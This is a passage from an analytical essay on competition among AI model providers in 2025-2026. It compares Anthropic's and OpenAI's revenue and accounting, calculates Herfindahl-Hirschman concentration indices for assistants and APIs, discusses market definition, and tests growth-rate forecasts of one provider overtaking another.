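### What the providers earn

Unlike Ramp's data and the surveys, the providers' own revenue covers customers of every size and country. Anthropic's revenue, which is now public, was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its amended prospectus gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and slightly above the $16.8 billion in earlier press accounts.

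These amounts are recognised revenue, meaning money the company has earned by delivering a service during the period. If a customer pays $1,200 on December 1 for a year's subscription, only $100 of it counts as December revenue. Headlines usually give run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, typically the latest month times twelve. Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion in July means that it was taking in about $5.4 billion a month, but its recognised revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

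A run rate is not necessarily inflated. Anthropic's was $65 billion in July, close to four times its third-quarter revenue, or $67.8 billion. Extrapolating from the growth before July is riskier. The run rate had risen about 18% a month from $47 billion in May, according to figures Willison (2026) relays from the *Financial Times*, but revenue needed to grow only about 4% a month in August and September to reach the third-quarter total. According to SaaStr, the company added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue in the third quarter after adding $6.8 billion in the second, the first time the increase had shrunk.

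Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts caused part of the slowdown, reducing its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. When share is measured in money, a provider that cuts its prices can lose share even while customers send it more work.

OpenAI's comparable run rate was more than $40 billion in August 2026. You and Bye put it at $13 billion a year earlier. The *Financial Times* reported that it had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, which puts it near $30 billion at the end of June. Anthropic's run rate had more than tripled from $9 billion in the first three months of the year and reached $47 billion in May, so Anthropic must have overtaken OpenAI in the spring, around the time it did so on Ramp.

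However, the two companies record revenue differently. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) attributes the difference to a judgement about who is selling to the customer. A provider that is the seller (the "principal") reports the whole price, while one acting for the cloud company (the "agent") reports only its share. Accountants consider both treatments acceptable.

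Counting only Anthropic's own share of sales through cloud marketplaces would have a modest effect on the ranking. An unnamed source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that doing so would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%, which would leave it $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, so the estimate implies that the cloud companies keep very roughly 12% to 20% of those sales, which is plausible.

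Anthropic almost certainly also earns more than OpenAI from businesses alone. Reducing Anthropic's $65 billion by 10% for the difference in accounting, and counting only the roughly 80% that comes from businesses, leaves about $47 billion. OpenAI earns slightly more than $40 billion from all its customers, including millions of ChatGPT subscribers.

This comparison doesn't establish that companies spend more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. Customers' spending on OpenAI's models includes the share Microsoft keeps when it sells them, but OpenAI's revenue doesn't, and nobody in this comparison has quantified that share. If those sales are large, businesses spend more on OpenAI's models than its accounts suggest. The comparison also omits Google, because Gemini earns money through cloud contracts, office software and subscriptions that also cover other products.

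Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated in a few customers. The five largest supplied about 25% of it, or about $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them could change Anthropic's market share more than a year of adding small customers would.

Of the measures below, only Andreessen Horowitz's survey has OpenAI in the lead.

| Source | What it counts | Who leads | Known bias |
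|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | Share of AI work in production, from 150 technical leaders | Anthropic, 32% to OpenAI's 25% | Menlo has a stake in Anthropic; leaves out assistants such as ChatGPT |
| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | Estimated API spending, from 495 US decision-makers | Anthropic, 40% to 27% | Same stake and same gap; infers dollars from use |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Spending on models, from 100 chief information officers | OpenAI, about 56% | The firm has a stake in OpenAI; small sample |
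| Kharazian, October 2026 | Percentage of US firms on Ramp that pay each provider | Anthropic, 44.8% to 40.6% | Leans towards startups; misses bundled Gemini; counts every firm equally |
| SaaStr, October 2026 | Share of token spending by firms on Ramp | Anthropic, 60.5% | A few heavy spenders decide it; leaves out subscriptions |
| Axios, September 2026 | Run-rate revenue from all customers | Anthropic, $65 billion to $40 billion | Includes consumers; the two companies record partner sales differently |

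## How concentrated the market is by the index regulators use

Economists and antitrust agencies usually reduce a list of market shares to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market, whose squared shares add up to 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight. One firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each add 250 together, so an error in the leader's share matters far more than leaving out a few small firms.

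Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms. A market with an HHI of 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four firms of equal size, however many firms it has. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this interpretation to a 1969 paper by Adelman.

An older measure simply adds up the shares of the largest firms, usually four:

CR4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

Weinstock (1982) pointed out in *Using the Herfindahl Index to Measure Concentration* that the combined share of four firms doesn't show how they compare with one another. Four firms with 20% each have a combined share of 80%, and so do four firms with 55%, 20%, 4% and 1%, but the squares of their shares add up to 1,600 in the first case and 3,442 in the second.

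### The 1,800 line

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers under joint guidelines. The current guidelines, from 2023, treat a market that scores between 1,000 and 1,800 on the index as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The previous version, from 2010, set those ranges at 1,500 to 2,500 and above 2,500. According to *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the agencies had also used the 1,800 threshold from 1982 to 2010, so the looser standard lasted 13 years.

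The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 merger guidelines would remain the agency's framework because rewriting guidelines is slow and expensive. Brown (2026) reports in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that the agency also uses them for AI mergers, and quotes an FTC lawyer who finds them useful because the field is so volatile.

The threshold for a highly concentrated market, a score of 1,800, is equivalent to about 5.6 equal firms. A market made up of only the five large American rivals that David Sacks cited in 2025 would have been highly concentrated even if they had split it evenly, because five equal firms score 2,000.

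The agencies use the line to screen mergers, presuming that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. Merging two firms with shares a and b replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which adds 2ab. Based on October 2026 web visits, a merger of Gemini and Claude would add 2 × 24.7 × 11.7, or 578 points. If OpenAI bought Perplexity, which has a 0.8% share, the index would rise by only 91 points. The guidelines do not bind courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and they don't forbid a company to grow past the line by attracting customers.

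### Consumer assistants since February 2025

The index can be calculated from Similarweb's visit shares, as published by Momentic. In February 2025 ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits to the seven assistants, which adds 76.5² = 5,852 points. DeepSeek's 12.1% adds 146, Gemini's 5.6% adds 31 and Perplexity's 2.2% adds 5. Claude, Copilot and Grok add about 5 in total. The sum is roughly 6,040, or 1.7 effective firms.

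For October 2026, ChatGPT adds 3,204 points to the index, Gemini 610, Claude 137, DeepSeek 12, and the other three about 5 combined. The total is roughly 3,970, equivalent to 2.5 effective firms. The table applies the same calculation to the other months.

| Month | ChatGPT's share | Top four combined | HHI | Effective firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | 76.5% | 96.4% | 6,040 | 1.7 |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 95.5% | 6,350 | 1.6 |
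| Oct 2025 | 73.1% | 93.9% | 5,580 | 1.8 |
| Jan 2026 | 64.5% | 94.7% | 4,740 | 2.1 |
| Apr 2026 | 54.7% | 94.4% | 3,840 | 2.6 |
| Jul 2026 | 55.3% | 95.9% | 3,920 | 2.6 |
| Oct 2026 | 56.6% | 96.5% | 3,970 | 2.5 |

The index fell by about a third, with nearly all of the drop between October 2025 and April 2026. The combined share of the top four assistants, an older measure of concentration, was practically the same at the end as at the beginning. Use became more even among the leading assistants, while those outside the top four remained tiny.

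The index stopped falling in the spring of 2026 and has risen by about 130 points since April. That rise is too small to show that the market is concentrating again, because Similarweb's figures are estimates and moving a single percentage point of visits from Gemini to ChatGPT would raise the index by about 65. The index is still more than twice the 1,800 threshold.

That last result holds under other ways of counting. The index is about 3,380 when calculated from unique visitors in September 2026, compared with 4,060 from visits that month. Graphite's count, which adds app sessions, gives more than 6,500, because ChatGPT's share of over 81% alone contributes that much.

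Momentic's list leaves out Meta AI and the big Chinese assistants. Adding them would lower the index, but probably not below 1,800. One extra assistant as large as Gemini would bring October's figure down to about 2,940, and it would take four to bring it below that level.

National markets are above the threshold too. The United States scored about 4,460 in October, and the September shares give about 5,030 for the United Kingdom. Russia has the lowest score of the 19 countries, about 3,160, because DeepSeek gets nearly a third of visits there. In Italy, Gemini and ChatGPT are almost level, and the score is about 3,960, close to the worldwide figure for October. A market split almost evenly between two providers can therefore score about the same as one with a single leader and a distant second and third.

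### Business spending

Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the model API market in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The squares of those shares add up to 2,770. Other firms held the remaining 12%, so these estimates put the index between 2,770 and 2,914, the total if one firm had all of that 12%.

Menlo estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had 50% of spending, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Those three shares give an index of 2,693 before counting the other 31%. How much that 31% adds depends on how many firms shared it. If dozens did, the index barely changed between 2023 and 2025 and may have risen. OpenAI lost its lead, but Anthropic and Google together grew from 19% of spending to 61%, so the market changed leaders without necessarily becoming much less concentrated.

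Ramp's adoption rates can't go into the formula because they overlap, but its figures for customers' token spending can. Anthropic's 60.5% share of that spending in late October contributes 3,660 points by itself.

### Why published figures range from 490 to 5,539

Researchers who calculate the index for the model market get very different results, mostly because they are counting different things.

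| Source | What the shares divide | Date | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu | Models released, by country | 2026, to July | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |
| Calculated from Momentic | Web visits to seven assistants | Oct 2026 | 3,970 | 2.5 firms |
| Calculated from Menlo Ventures | API spending | 2025 | 2,770 to 2,914 | 3.4 to 3.6 firms |
| Du | Market for running models | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 firms |
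| Akimitsu | Usage on OpenRouter | Jul 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 firms |
| Akimitsu | Models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 firms |

Akimitsu takes usage shares from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many providers' models through one connection. The largest provider there had 19% on July 20, 2026, and no other reached 16%. The resulting index of 1,149 is a lower bound, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small providers, which OpenRouter reports only as a combined total.

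A more serious problem is who uses OpenRouter. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there, while DeepSeek gets 3.5% of web visits to the seven assistants. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered OpenRouter's data for *Economies of Open Intelligence* but used another source. They found that OpenRouter has a limited user base and favours models that lack an API elsewhere. Its customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so their spending is likely to be more spread out than that of companies contracted to one provider.

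Akimitsu calls the OpenRouter figure a proxy, but it supports one of the paper's main claims, that models are the least concentrated layer of the AI industry, below cloud computing at 1,410 and far below some steps in chipmaking. If the index were calculated from Menlo's spending shares instead of OpenRouter's usage shares, models would score well above cloud computing.

The figure of about 490 is based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, 164 in all. It is a reasonable measure of how many organisations can build advanced models, and the result, equivalent to about 20 developers releasing equal numbers of models, is encouraging. But each model counts once regardless of how many people use it, so the figure doesn't measure which models people use.

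Grouping the same kind of data by country gives an index of 5,539 for 2026. Grouping can only raise the index, as a merger does, because it treats OpenAI and Anthropic as one American firm. That makes sense for someone worried about what a single government could restrict, but a customer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic still has two sellers. Akimitsu marks the 2026 figure as provisional because it rests on only 23 models. The figure for 2025, the last full year, is more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of at least 4,040, up from 2,977 in 2023.

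*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices, reports the clearest downward trend in the index, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later and 2,086 in early 2026. Over the same three years, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and the top four providers' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

Du calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated" under the American guidelines. That label fits the 2010 thresholds, but the 2023 guidelines had replaced them more than two years before the paper came out. All five of Du's figures are above 1,800, the current threshold for a highly concentrated market.

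The paper also doesn't specify whether its market shares are based on revenue, tokens or something else. It describes collecting data on prices, training costs and other model features, but not on sales. DeepSeek's 13% would make more sense as a share of tokens than of revenue, because its models are cheap. Either way, Du's figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

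Longpre and colleagues measured developers' shares of open-weight models by downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They counted one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old, which automated software often downloads without anyone using them. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the shares of the ten most downloaded developers give an index of roughly 460 to 570, depending on how other developers split the remaining downloads.

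The top developer on that list, with 16.4%, is a community that repackages other companies' models to run on ordinary computers. When the researchers credited downloads of repackaged models to the original developers, they still found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost their dominance since 2022. But they also saw signs that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen could be forming a new concentrated group.

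### Which products belong in the same market

All these calculations assume a definition of the market. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) illustrates how much that definition matters with Jeff Bezos's 2020 testimony to Congress that Amazon had less than 1% of global retail. Even if that figure is accurate, a shopper who wants a book delivered tomorrow would learn very little from it about the choice of sellers.

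American regulators define a market by asking which products customers would accept as substitutes. A common method is the hypothetical monopolist test, which the Department of Justice's *Market Definition* sets out. Investigators imagine that one company sells every product in a group, then ask whether that company would profit from making its terms slightly worse, typically by raising a price by 5%, while everything outside the group stays the same. The group is a market unless so many customers would leave for products outside it that the change would be unprofitable, in which case the group is too narrow.

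Coding agents such as Claude Code show how the test works. Suppose one company owned all of them, charged each of 100 programmers $100 a month, and spent $40 serving each one. Its monthly profit would be $6,000. At $105 it would make $65 per programmer, so the increase is profitable if at least 93 stay. If eight or more would go back to copying code out of a chat window, coding agents are part of a larger market. The real answer depends on how programmers respond to price changes, which the providers are in the best position to know.

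The 5% price test needs a small adjustment for free assistants, because a 5% increase on a price of zero is still zero. The guidelines also count any worsening of terms, which for ChatGPT could mean lower message limits or more adverts. If enough people would respond by going back to a search engine, the market includes search too, and Google would probably be the leader.

Assistants and APIs look like separate markets because they have different customers and different prices, two of the practical signs the guidelines list. A company can't run its customer-service software on a $20 subscription, and most people who want help with a letter don't need an interface that charges by the token. Assistants and APIs also have different leaders, with ChatGPT far ahead among assistants and Anthropic ahead in API spending.

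The best argument for a single market is that one general-purpose model can serve all these customers, so a provider that is strong in one area can quickly enter another. Under the guidelines, regulators define a market only by what customers would switch to, and consider what suppliers could do when they assess new entry and calculate shares.

Coding agents are harder to assign to a market. They could be a narrower market within the API market, since the guidelines allow one market to sit inside another. Regulators can also group products that aren't substitutes, as they do with different kinds of hospital care, if competition works similarly for all of them. That seems doubtful here, because Anthropic's lead is much wider in programming than in API spending as a whole. Menlo's shares for programming, 54% and 21%, alone give a score of 3,357, so a narrower definition makes the market look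 more concentrated.

### Concentration and market power

Even when the market is defined correctly, many economists distrust the index as a sign of market power. Akimitsu summarises several of their objections. In 2019 Berry and colleagues warned against returning to the older approach of inferring market power directly from concentration. Shapiro argued the same year that a national figure may not match any market in which customers actually choose, and that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from worse ones.

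Later research supports the point about boundaries. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one. The chain's national share grows, and the town's shoppers have more choice. Benkard and colleagues found that the median index for narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019.

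According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2010 merger guidelines centered on preventing market power, while the 2023 version puts more emphasis on market structure. A high score on the index is a reasonable basis for a closer look at a merger, since a merger is hard to undo, but it is weaker evidence against a company that grew on its own.

The consumer assistants' score of 3,970 would worry a regulator in most industries, but someone who dislikes ChatGPT can open Gemini in a few seconds and pay nothing. ChatGPT's visitors return more often than its rivals' do, which raises the index, and they may return because they prefer it or merely out of habit. OpenRouter's score is much lower, at 1,149, but that doesn't help a company that can't easily leave its provider.

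The index also describes a single month, so a high value doesn't mean that newcomers have little chance against ChatGPT. It stood at 6,040 in February 2025, and by April 2026 Gemini's share of visits had risen nearly fivefold.

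## Reading market share and growth rates together

Growth rates alone don't show which AI provider leads the market. In the year to October 2026, Claude's web visits rose 536%, Gemini's rose 123% and ChatGPT's fell 2%. ChatGPT still had more visits than the other six assistants combined, according to Similarweb's estimates.

### How growth changes a share

A provider with V visits out of a total of T has a share of V/T. If its visits grow by a fraction g while the total grows by G, its new share is V(1 + g) divided by T(1 + G). In other words:

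new share = old share × (1 + own growth) / (1 + market growth)

Total visits to the seven assistants grew 27% over the year, from 8.43 billion a month to 10.68 billion. The table compares the formula's results with the shares Momentic published.

| Assistant | Share, Oct 2025 | Own growth | Calculation | Result | Published share, Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1% | −2% | 73.1 × 0.98 / 1.27 | 56.4% | 56.6% |
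| Gemini | 14.0% | +123% | 14.0 × 2.23 / 1.27 | 24.6% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 2.3% | +536% | 2.3 × 6.36 / 1.27 | 11.5% | 11.7% |

The small differences come from rounding. ChatGPT lost 16.5 points of share but only about 120 million of its 6.17 billion monthly visits. If its visits had not fallen at all, its share would still have dropped to 57.6%. To keep 73.1%, it would have needed nearly 1.7 billion more visits a month.

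A provider can also lose share while growing quickly. In the United States, ChatGPT's visits rose 14% over the year, but the total rose 37%, so its share fell by nearly 13 points to 62.9%. OpenAI's revenue is a more extreme case. According to estimates by You and Bye, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $65 billion, or from 30% of the pair's revenue to 62%. OpenAI's nearly doubled in those eight months, but its share fell from 70% to 38%.

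ChatGPT's fall in share is therefore weak evidence about its market power. It shows that rivals can win new usage, but not that existing users would leave if ChatGPT became worse or more expensive.

### Why small providers grow fastest

Claude's growth rate was more than four times Gemini's, but Gemini added more monthly visits, about 1.46 billion to Claude's 1.05 billion. Gemini started the year with 1.18 billion monthly visits and Claude with 197 million. In October 2025, 1% growth at ChatGPT equaled about 62 million visits, which would have been 31% growth at Claude.

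A provider can grow faster than a larger rival and still add fewer visits. From May to October 2026, Claude's visits grew 32% and ChatGPT's grew 9%, but ChatGPT added 483 million visits and Claude added 301 million. The change in market share, in percentage points, is a fairer comparison than growth rate or added visits because it accounts for both a provider's size and the growth in total visits. Over the full year, Gemini gained 10.7 points and Claude gained 9.4.

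In Similarweb's figures for app users, the ranking by growth is almost the reverse of the ranking by size, with Claude first and ChatGPT last. Similarweb attributes this to ChatGPT's larger base, but it also calls the growth rate "the leading indicator of where the market is headed next". That claim is too strong, because part of a small product's growth rate comes from its small base, and that part shrinks as the product grows. Perplexity came second in the growth ranking, ahead of Gemini, while its website was losing visits month after month.

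One way to remove the effect is to add the competitors' revenue together. You and Bye did this with OpenAI and Anthropic because Anthropic had been growing from far behind. The pair's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so the fast growth was not just one small company catching up with a larger one.

### Growth from month to month, and the effect on concentration

Percentage growth is awkward to compare over different periods. A 100% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves a provider where it started, although the two percentages add up to +50%. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of the growth factor solves this. Doubling is ln 2 = 0.69 and halving is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the two cancel. Dividing an annual growth rate measured this way by twelve gives the average monthly rate.

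The logarithm of a share is the logarithm of the provider's visits minus that of the total. A share therefore grows at the difference between the two growth rates:

rate of change of share = share × (own growth − average growth)

The average here weights each provider's growth by its share, so it equals the growth of the total. With only two providers, the formula becomes share × (1 − share) × the gap between their growth rates. If one grows ten percentage points a month faster than the other, it gains only about 0.2 points of share a month when its share is 2%, but 2.5 points when its share is 50%. A small provider can therefore outgrow the leader for a long time before its share rises noticeably.

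The same formula shows when concentration rises. The HHI is the sum of squared shares, so its rate of change is:

rate of change of HHI = 2 × sum of [share² × (own growth − average growth)]

The concentration index rises when the large providers grow faster than the market. ChatGPT accounts for about 81% of the October index for web visits. In the year to October 2026, its visits fell 2% while total visits rose 27%, and the index dropped from 5,580 to 3,970. From April to October, its visits rose 10% while total visits rose only about 6%, so the index rose by about 130 points. Claude's visits grew 52% in those six months, but Claude was too small for that to prevent the increase.

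### Working out when one provider will overtake another

If two providers keep growing at constant rates, the time until the smaller one catches up is:

time = ln(larger size / smaller size) / (smaller one's log growth − larger one's log growth)

If visits to ChatGPT and Claude kept changing at the previous year's rates, Claude would pass ChatGPT in August 2027. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 6.05 billion visits and Claude had 1.25 billion, a ratio of 4.84. Over the previous year, Claude's visits grew by a factor of 6.36 while ChatGPT's fell by 2%, so the log of the ratio shrank by ln 6.36 − ln 0.98 = 1.87. The remaining gap of ln 4.84 = 1.58 would close in 1.58 / 1.87 = 0.84 years, or about ten months. Growth rates from other periods give very different dates.

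| Period used to measure growth | Claude | ChatGPT | Time until Claude overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to October 2026 | +536% | −2% | 10 months |
| April to October 2026 | +52% | +10% | 2.4 years |
| July to October 2026 | +29% | +11% | 2.6 years |
| September to October 2026 | +24% | +2% | 8 months |
| May to September 2026 | +6% | +6% | never |

The ten-month estimate is also implausible because Claude would have to add about 4.7 billion monthly visits by August 2027, roughly twice the 2.25 billion that all seven assistants together added in the past year.

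The last row covers Claude's five flat months. Its monthly visits had grown from 290 million in February to 824 million in April, when ChatGPT had about 5.5 billion. If that growth rate had continued and ChatGPT had stayed level, Claude would have overtaken it by August. Instead, Claude had 950 million visits in August, less than a fifth of ChatGPT's. Its monthly visits then rose by 241 million in October.

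Gemini's growth did not last, even though it had been gaining steadily on ChatGPT for nine months. ChatGPT had 8.1 times Gemini's visits in August 2025 and 1.9 times in May 2026. At that pace, Gemini would have caught up in about four months, in September 2026. But Gemini's visits peaked in May and its share in June, and by October ChatGPT's lead had widened to 2.3 times.

Both forecasts failed because the formula assumes constant growth, while AI assistants tend to grow in jumps. The formula is still useful for testing a claim, since it shows how much growth the claim requires.

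### The forecasts of Anthropic passing OpenAI

Revenue is a better test because the forecasts were public and Anthropic has already overtaken OpenAI. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected reports of each company's annualised revenue from the point where it reached $1 billion, and fitted a constant growth rate to each. Anthropic's revenue had been multiplying by 10 each year and OpenAI's by 3.4. The fitted lines crossed in August 2026, at about $43 billion.

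Epoch also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to a factor of 7 a year since July 2025, which moved the projected date of its overtaking OpenAI to December. Press reports suggested that both companies expected still slower growth in 2026, with OpenAI budgeting for a factor of about 2.2 and Anthropic for 4 at most. At those rates, the overtaking formula gives about 17 months, starting from about $21 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

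| Basis of the forecast | Anthropic passes OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Trend since each company reached $1 billion | August 2026 |
| Anthropic's slower trend since July 2025 | December 2026 |
| The companies' own expectations | Mid-2027 at the earliest |
| What happened | By early April 2026 |

Anthropic announced on April 6 that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, according to company statements that Willison (2026) collected. Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, wrote that Anthropic's run rate had been $19 billion about a month earlier and that OpenAI's had topped $25 billion at the end of February. In *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers used OpenAI's more recent statement, from a week earlier, that it was earning $2 billion a month, and also concluded that Anthropic had moved ahead.

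Every forecast gave too late a date. Epoch's main estimate was about four months off, and the version that accounted for Anthropic's recent slowdown was eight months off. Epoch's newsletter had called extending the trend "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", since such rapid growth usually slows, but Anthropic's growth sped up. At tenfold annual growth, its run rate would have been about $16.5 billion on April 6, little more than half the actual figure. Anthropic's managers also underestimated its growth. Muppidi reports that in December they projected $32 billion for the end of 2026, and the company was on course to pass that about eight months early.

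The actual date fell within Epoch's 90% interval of February 2026 to April 2027. But Epoch made clear that the interval covered only statistical noise around a constant trend, not the possibility of the trend changing. A 14-month range is also wide enough that the date could have fallen inside it by luck.

The growth rates also changed order after the crossing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, and OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about 50%, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's revenue then stalled, ending November at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini,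 2026).

Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Since the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had each grown by roughly a quarter, Anthropic from $65 billion and OpenAI from about $40 billion to about $50 billion. Anthropic's lead widened from $25 billion to $31 billion, but its share of their combined revenue stayed at 62%. A reporter could truthfully describe these months as Anthropic pulling away, based on the dollar gap, or as no change, based on revenue share. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, points out that the filing with the $81 billion figure also included a warning that growth could slow sharply.

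The date when Anthropic passed OpenAI in annualized revenue also depends on how each company records sales through cloud partners. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion by its own accounting but $70 billion by Anthropic's method, which includes the full price of partner sales. Press reports in September had used the higher number. If the ratio was the same in the spring, OpenAI's $25 billion would have been about $35 billion by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic would have passed it a few weeks later than reported, probably by May.

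The larger effect is on the September comparison. Anthropic's run rate was then somewhere between July's $65 billion and October's $81 billion, so customers were paying about as much for OpenAI's models as for Anthropic's. Anthropic still kept far more of the money, because the cloud companies' cut is a small part of its revenue. The full price is the better measure of whose models businesses depend on, and by that measure the two companies were much closer than the headlines suggested.

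### Customers, overlap and seasons

A provider's total usage is its number of customers multiplied by how much each one uses, so either can drive its growth. According to Rijo, monthly visitors to Claude's website rose from 16.8 million to 111 million in the year to August 2026, and visits rose from 148 million to 950 million. Visits per person fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6, so all the growth in visits came from new visitors.

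Similarweb attributes ChatGPT's more frequent visits per person to experience, as most of its visitors have used it since 2022 or 2023, while most of Claude's users started in 2026. If Claude's 119 million visitors in September had visited as often as ChatGPT's, its share of visits would have been about 13% instead of 9.8%. Experience may not raise Claude's share that much, though, because people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and disliked it have already left, and those who remain may always have been the most enthusiastic.

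Web visits can also stay flat while a product grows. From May to August, Claude's visits hardly changed, but it gained unique visitors and its apps kept growing. A chart of web share would show a stall even though the business as a whole hadn't stalled.

Use per business customer can change enormously. Sacra, a private-company research firm, counts more than 11,900 Anthropic customers that each brought in at least $100,000. A firm that moves from one $20 monthly plan to a $100,000 annual contract increases its spending more than 400 times without changing Ramp's adoption rates. At OpenAI, by contrast, Landymore reports that insiders blamed flat revenue in the autumn on customers not increasing their spending. Ramp's figure for firms paying OpenAI was 40.6% in both September and October.

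When customers buy from several providers, one provider can gain customers without another losing them. Ramp found in January that 79% of the firms paying Anthropic also paid OpenAI, and that about 4% of each company's customers cancelled every month. Ramp concluded that Anthropic was growing by adding existing OpenAI customers, not by replacing OpenAI. The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because 77% of all firms paying for AI that month paid OpenAI, so Anthropic's customers were about as likely to pay OpenAI as AI buyers overall.

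The growth of the overlap is better evidence for Ramp's conclusion. In January, 16% of firms paid both companies. A year earlier the share was at most 4%, because only 4% of firms paid Anthropic at all, so the overlap at least quadrupled. Ramp gives 8% for the earlier date, but that figure can't have been measured on the same basis.

The pattern may have changed in the spring. In April, Anthropic gained 3.8 points in Ramp's data and OpenAI lost 2.9, while the share of firms paying for any AI rose by only 0.2 points. Nearly all of Anthropic's gain that month must have come from firms that already paid for AI, and some firms dropped OpenAI. It is unclear from the totals whether they were the same firms.

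Seasons also affect the figures. ChatGPT's visits rose 11% from July to October 2026, but they had risen about 8% over the same months of 2025, so much of the increase may be people returning from summer holidays. Seasonal effects cancel out in the overtaking formula if they are equal for both providers, but that is unlikely when one has more students and the other more programmers.

Comparing the same month in two years removes most seasonal effects, but only if that month was normal. ChatGPT's visits were down 2% in October 2026 from a year earlier because October 2025 was its busiest month on record. Its visits barely changed between the two Septembers. Mowshowitz mentions claims that business customers use less AI in the third quarter. If they do, part of Anthropic's slowdown was seasonal, but the company's size has changed so much from one summer to the next that its own history can't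 show whether there is a seasonal pattern.

### How to read a headline about share

Rijo's headline, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, is accurate, and it makes a good example.

1. Find out what the total includes. These are visits to Claude's website, so they leave out the API and Claude Code in the programmer's own tools, where Anthropic earns much of its money. Similarweb itself describes its figure for Claude's share of traffic as "not a market-share figure".
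2. Write down the size at both dates. Claude went from 148 million visits to 950 million, a gain of about 800 million a month.
3. Compare the growth with that of the total over the same dates. Claude far outgrew the other assistants, and its share rose from about 2% to between 9% and 10%.
4. Split the period. Claude's visits rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, which accounts for more than three quarters of the year's gain, and they were flat from May. "Claude is growing 540% a year" would have been a poor description of August.
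5. Ask whether the growth came from more customers or from more use by each, and whether rivals lost any. Claude's came from new visitors, while ChatGPT's traffic held up.
6. Check that the method didn't change. Microsoft moved Copilot to a new web address in September and October 2026. Counting only the old address, its visits fell 52% in October, but counting both, they were flat.
7. If the article predicts an overtaking date, repeat the calculation with growth over a month, a quarter and a year. When the answers are years apart, as they are for Claude and ChatGPT, ignore the date.

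## What pushes the market toward a single provider

Whether one provider ends up with the whole market depends on whether a lead makes further gains easier, so past growth can't predict it. Economists call the extreme case tipping, in which each gain makes the next one easier until one provider has nearly the whole market.

Korinek and Vipra list the forces that tipped earlier digital markets toward one dominant firm: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and users' inertia. They think network effects matter much less for AI models, since a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when someone else joins. The other forces do apply, and companies that already make phones, browsers and office software can also use those products to reach users.

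### Scale

Developing a model is a fixed cost, F, which stays the same whether the provider sells a million tokens or a trillion. Serving each unit adds a further cost, c. A provider that sells q units therefore has:

average cost = F/q + c

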